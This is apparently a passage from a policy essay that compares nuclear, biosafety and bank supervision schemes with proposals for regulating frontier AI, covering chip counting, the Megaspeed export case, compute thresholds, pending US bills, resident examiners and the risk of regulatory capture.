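The ASL-3 protections remain in force. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Once a model could help design new weapons of these kinds, the company promises to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. In 2025 the protections included more than 100 security controls, as well as filters that checked requests and answers in real time. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October Anthropic finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, designed to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

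ASL-3 probably lasted because it is the level most like a biosafety level. It mainly concerns weapons that predate the models, so specialists could tell Anthropic which steps amateurs fail at and where a model's help would matter. The company could therefore define the threshold before any model reached it.

The policy has three other capability thresholds, for novel chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems in sensitive settings, and for automated research. All three still trigger duties, but the duties for the last two are mostly to monitor, investigate and report. The policy has no threshold for hacking, although hacking was one reason Anthropic held back its first Mythos-class model.

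## Which features of the older tiers still work for AI

Anthropic kept one level of its scale and dropped most of the rest. Lawmakers could likewise keep parts of the older schemes and drop others, because each scheme combines several mechanisms, some of which work even when nobody can measure the danger.

### Counting chips

Nuclear inspectors count a material that bomb makers can't do without. They couldn't count a model's weights the way they count plutonium, but they could count the chips that train and run it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each kind of nuclear equipment that exporting countries jointly control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Large data centers are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, and cooling and other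 equipment roughly double that, so 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts and a building that satellites can photograph.

The balance equation works for chips too. Someone who takes a chip from a rack leaves an empty slot, and because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, the amount unaccounted for should be zero, as it is for sealed fuel at a power reactor. An inspector wouldn't even have to count them all. Suppose 1% of the chips on a site's list are missing. If the inspector picks 300 entries at random and goes to look for them, the probability of finding at least one gap is

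1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%,

whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, a thief would have to take more than thirty significant quantities before the alarm became that likely. An operator could still cheat by borrowing chips from another site for the day, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit several sites at once.

Deciding how many missing chips matter is harder. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. One chip therefore does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips. That is the nearest thing to a significant quantity of chips, but the number falls as training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, reaching the same ability takes about 3,600 chips two years later. The regulator does benefit from the fact that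 chips age faster than plutonium. Plutonium diverted in 1990 is still usable in a bomb, while a chip bought in 2024 will be slow and worn by about 2030, so a country that relies on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling them.

### The Megaspeed case

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the best-known test of whether anyone can track those chips is the case of Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators began examining in 2024 whether the company was routing Nvidia chips to China. The case later moved to the Justice Department. As of December 1, 2026, no charges were public, and neither the Justice Department nor the FBI had confirmed an investigation.

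Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that same week. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang admitted after 11 hours that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, and said Nvidia hadn't known. CBS News reports in *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) that the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called this willful blindness. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Nvidia had really "counted every one" of the chips it shipped to Megaspeed, as Huang had told Bloomberg earlier in the year. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings.

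The Senate argument over Megaspeed, which is still under investigation, was about a count that the seller had made. Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA checks the operator's count of nuclear material. Commerce officials visit some foreign buyers of advanced chips, but no permanent inspectorate keeps a list of every chip and checks a sample. Estimates of smuggling are therefore imprecise. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one place could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

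Better counting of chips would not show who uses them remotely. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. In that case every chip would be accounted for, so a regulator would also need records of who rents the chips. That means putting duties on cloud companies as well as on chip sellers.

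Belfield's plan for verifying chips begins with a unique identifier for each chip and a registry of owners. It then adds custody records and random audits, followed by features built into the chips. Auditors could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was busy, not what it was doing.

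The time a chip takes to answer a server can also show roughly where the chip is. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 17 milliseconds for an answer from a chip in Guangzhou, even if the signal traveled at the speed of light. A chip in Singapore can answer in one or two milliseconds. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, proposed location checks for exported chips. These checks fail if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies a chip, and they can't detect remote use.

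Chip counting therefore suits only dangers that need many chips. Belfield acknowledges that the whole approach depends on scale, and that better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would make it much less attractive.

### Cutoffs that send an inspector

In some of the older schemes, the cutoff decides only how much attention a site gets. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a site that holds or handles no more than five kilograms of plutonium a year gets at most one routine inspection a year, and larger sites can get many more. Such a cutoff has to be easy to check and the inspections have to be useful, but it isn't meant to mark where a site becomes dangerous.

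Training compute meets the first condition, which is why Heim and Koessler would use it as a first filter and why the EU lets developers rebut the presumption that models above its compute threshold are risky. The American bills differ mostly in what they require above the threshold. Biometric Update reported that the bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require federal testing of models above the threshold before they go on the market.

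The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would divide developers into three classes. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The third class covers "very large" developers.

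Adding up spending over a rolling 36 months is a sensible way to catch fast growth. A company that suddenly started spending $100 million a month would cross the $1 billion line after ten months, without waiting for a calendar year to end. But the bill also requires revenue, so, like California's law, it misses laboratories that sell nothing. Dropping the revenue requirement would close this gap and affect few start-ups, since hardly any of them spend $1 billion.

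### Scores that officials can override

The Basel rules let supervisors move a bank out of the bucket set by its G-SIB score, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence about the damage the bank's failure would do. The Energy Department's hazard categories can also be adjusted. A facility's initial category depends on the quantities of material inside, and a fuller analysis can change it, for example because the material is in a form that doesn't disperse easily.

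Both schemes start with a number that classifies most cases correctly, so officials argue about only a few. AI has no such number, so a regulator would have to rely much more on judgment and treat test results for each hazard as evidence. Biosafety committees already work this way, but their approach carries over to AI only if somebody outside the company does the committee's job.

The rules for combining judgments then strongly affect how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose two panels review each model independently, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If either panel can put a model in the strict tier, together they miss 4% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 36% of harmless ones. If both must agree, they miss 36% and wrongly flag 4%. A regulator could let either panel trigger cheap duties, such as further testing, and require both to agree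 before imposing expensive ones. Real panels would read the same test results and share some blind spots, so they would do worse than this.

### Approving people and buildings

The select agent rules are the best precedent for controlling something that can be copied. About 230 American institutions are registered to hold listed agents, and they need approval before sending one to another institution. These controls depend on the government knowing who holds the agents.

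A regulator could know who holds the weights of frontier models that companies do not release, because only a handful of developers have them. The RAND security levels could serve as the standard for those developers' buildings. But a laboratory keeps a pathogen in a few rooms, whereas a company that serves a model worldwide loads the weights into data centers on several continents, many of which it does not own. A license would have to cover those sites too. Alternatively, the developer could keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip, so that data center staff never see a usable copy.

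Vetting has limits even for people who work with pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who worked with anthrax legitimately. Ivins died before any trial. Since 2012, US rules have required institutions to keep assessing the people who handle the most dangerous agents, because passing an initial check is weak evidence that someone will still be trustworthy years later. AI companies face the same threat from insiders.

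The law also treats model weights differently from the knowledge of how to make them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights as speech, so the government could require a license to release them. It probably does protect algorithms and academic research. If the government made AI research secret, courts would presume this unconstitutional unless officials could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The Atomic Energy Act does make some nuclear research secret, and Mark and Scher treat it as the closest precedent. Until Congress and the courts extend that precedent to AI, researchers can publish methods for training new models even if a license restricts the release of existing weights.

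### Examiners inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns at least two resident inspectors to each plant and limits each to seven years there, so that they don't grow too close to the operator. These inspectors, like the examiners at the largest banks, see problems between formal reviews and can ask about something odd on the day it happens.

On-site inspectors also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were assigned to the plant. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's London traders lost roughly $6 billion on derivatives while about 65 examiners from a single federal agency worked at the bank.

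Placing examiners inside companies suits AI developers better than any of the tiers does. Belfield expected regulation of frontier training to concern only five to ten companies, so twenty examiners at each would mean 200 people at most. Examiners don't need to know in advance which ability will turn out to be dangerous, and they can see how employees use a model internally, which a test at release comes too late to control. Hiring them would be difficult because anyone able to do the job could earn several times as much at an AI developer.

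By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the plan Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in November.

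| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government could stop | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of a model it finds unacceptably dangerous | Binding safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, liability for what models do to third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Release of any covered model without approval | A full licensing system |
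| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, with evaluators inside the companies | Risky training | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one |

The SAFE AI Act draft is closest to the nuclear model. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act's licensing as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Senator Schiff's title fits an idea he praised in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called truly independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

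An agency would struggle to enforce the SAFE AI Act's growth limits, for the same reason METR couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold. The draft also allows limits on the inputs to development, which an agency could check by counting chips. Amodei's wait would be easier to enforce than either, because an on-site examiner could see whether employees had started using the new model for research. Somebody would still have to decide which models count as much stronger.

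Unlike audits, the draft's liability rule could pay for damage after an accident, but only if the developer had the money. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and agree to share the cost of an accident at any operator's plant, which makes about $16 billion available. None of the AI proposals in the table is known to include a similar pool.

### Who chooses the examiner

Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, a company may be able to choose its own verification organization, and so could choose a lenient one. Resident inspectors don't raise this concern. Banks have used a similar freedom to choose their supervisors. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed its legal status, which moved it to a federal supervisor with a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that supervisor after the financial crisis.

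A 2013 study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. The law required the factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a common fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the assignment alone achieved. Pollution readings are also much more definite than judgments about an AI model, so AI auditors probably have more room to please a client.

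Letting a company choose its evaluator is a bigger problem than having it pay for the evaluation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the plants and firms it regulates, but a plant cannot pick its inspector. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and laboratories could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would prevent a laboratory from buying a good result outright, but an evaluator could still worry about next year's contract. The White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, which raises the same concern. A regulator could remove most of this concern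 by collecting the fees and assigning the evaluators itself.

### Reviews on a calendar

Officials must review the select agent list every two years, but nobody has to review the IAEA's significant quantities. A deadline makes officials decide whether to change the list, though it doesn't guarantee that they decide well.

A review every two years would be too slow for an AI compute cutoff, and even the delay before a law takes effect matters. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a compute cutoff written into the Act would be about five times too high by then. The draft partly covers this gap because the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

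Administrative law makes faster reviews difficult. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them before the rule binds anyone. Mark and Scher think this may prove too burdensome for AI, and that the administrative constraints are the largest legal obstacle to requiring approval for models. Congress could get around part of the problem by writing the schedule into the statute. The cutoff for notifying the government could fall by half every eight months unless the agency published reasons to leave it alone. An outdated number would then no longer stay in force by default. Because a falling cutoff also covers more harmless models, this approach suits light duties such as notification but not expensive security requirements.

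### An international body

National regulators license reactors, and the IAEA checks that governments account for their nuclear material, though proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often assume that the IAEA does the licensing. The Baruch Plan of 1946 came closest to creating an international licensing body. Under it, the United States offered to hand control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

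Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would regulate their own developers, and the agency would help them agree on common rules, then monitor compliance, and eventually try out audits of data centers. Under a companion agreement on chips, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. This copies the bargain behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries accept inspection and get access to civilian nuclear technology.

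The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 used, and require governments to declare and monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The limits are low because Barnett found that small experiments have produced many of the best methods. But universities and ordinary companies probably run far more clusters of that size than the roughly 1,300 nuclear sites the IAEA now has under safeguards. Chip counting is attractive because there are few sites to monitor, and the treaty would give up that advantage to catch more dangerous work.

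*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, found by searching academic databases and the web, that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy say the two technologies differ too much, since AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that many of the works use the analogy in ways that don't depend on close similarity. They use it to find concepts for describing rivalry between states, to warn against policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals thinkable.

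That reply is convincing, but it only defends using nuclear history as a source of ideas. Someone who wants to copy a cutoff or an inspection routine still needs the two technologies to be similar. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the sample leans toward people who found the comparison useful.

The history in the review gives little reason to expect an early agreement. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, who argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. China could see an agreement that rations American chips in the same way. Hatz also describes Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that complex safety technology is hard to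 share without a great deal of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets. An international body would therefore do better to begin with chips and buildings, since a foreign inspector learns little about how a model works from counting chips but may learn a lot from testing the model thoroughly.

Michael Vermeer's 2024 RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and describes when each precedent applies to AI. The nuclear model fits AI that could cause serious, widespread harm and takes enough resources to obtain that governments can monitor who has it. The internet's lighter rules fit AI that poses little risk. Encryption is a cautionary example, because the American government restricted exports of strong encryption software for years, then largely gave up around 2000, when anyone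 could download it.

Whether a model meets these conditions can change over time. A frontier model that took 300,000 chips to train meets the nuclear conditions while its developer keeps the weights private. If an open-weight model matches it three months later, the same abilities become as hard to contain as encryption software. An international agency could therefore have strong control over the development of new abilities and almost none over their spread.

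### Capture

Most of the features that carry over rely on somebody's judgment, which creates two risks. Companies may bend the regulator to their own interests, which economists call regulatory capture, and any close decision can turn into a dispute. Axios reported in December that David Sacks used the term "regulatory capture" for Amodei's plan. The fear is that a leading company will help write vague rules that it can afford to satisfy but a smaller rival can't. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 10% for a company with $50 million.

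Critics on the other side suspect a different kind of capture, in which a company weakens the rules that apply to itself. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim thought the draft seemed to put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

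Legal disputes could also weaken the system, even without regulatory capture. A developer whose model is placed in the strict tier can argue in court that the evaluators were wrong, and a case that takes a year will outlast the model. Mark and Scher don't expect constitutional claims to defeat an approval system, but they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when in development that entitlement begins.

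Fixed numbers don't prevent capture, because people bargain over numbers too, as they have over the IAEA's significant quantities and the measure of European banks' cross-border business. But people stop explaining a number once it is set, while an official who uses judgment can be made to give reasons every time, and other people can check them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inspector general found that the agency had let the Davis-Besse plant keep running partly to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. The public knows about this capture because the inspector general had the power to publish the finding.

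The worry that rules will burden small companies is easier to address through the design of the rules than through argument. Amodei's proposed wait would bind whoever had the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would not affect a start-up until it caught up. A team of ten resident examiners would hardly burden Google but could overwhelm a company of fifty people, which is a good reason to station examiners only where there are a great many chips.
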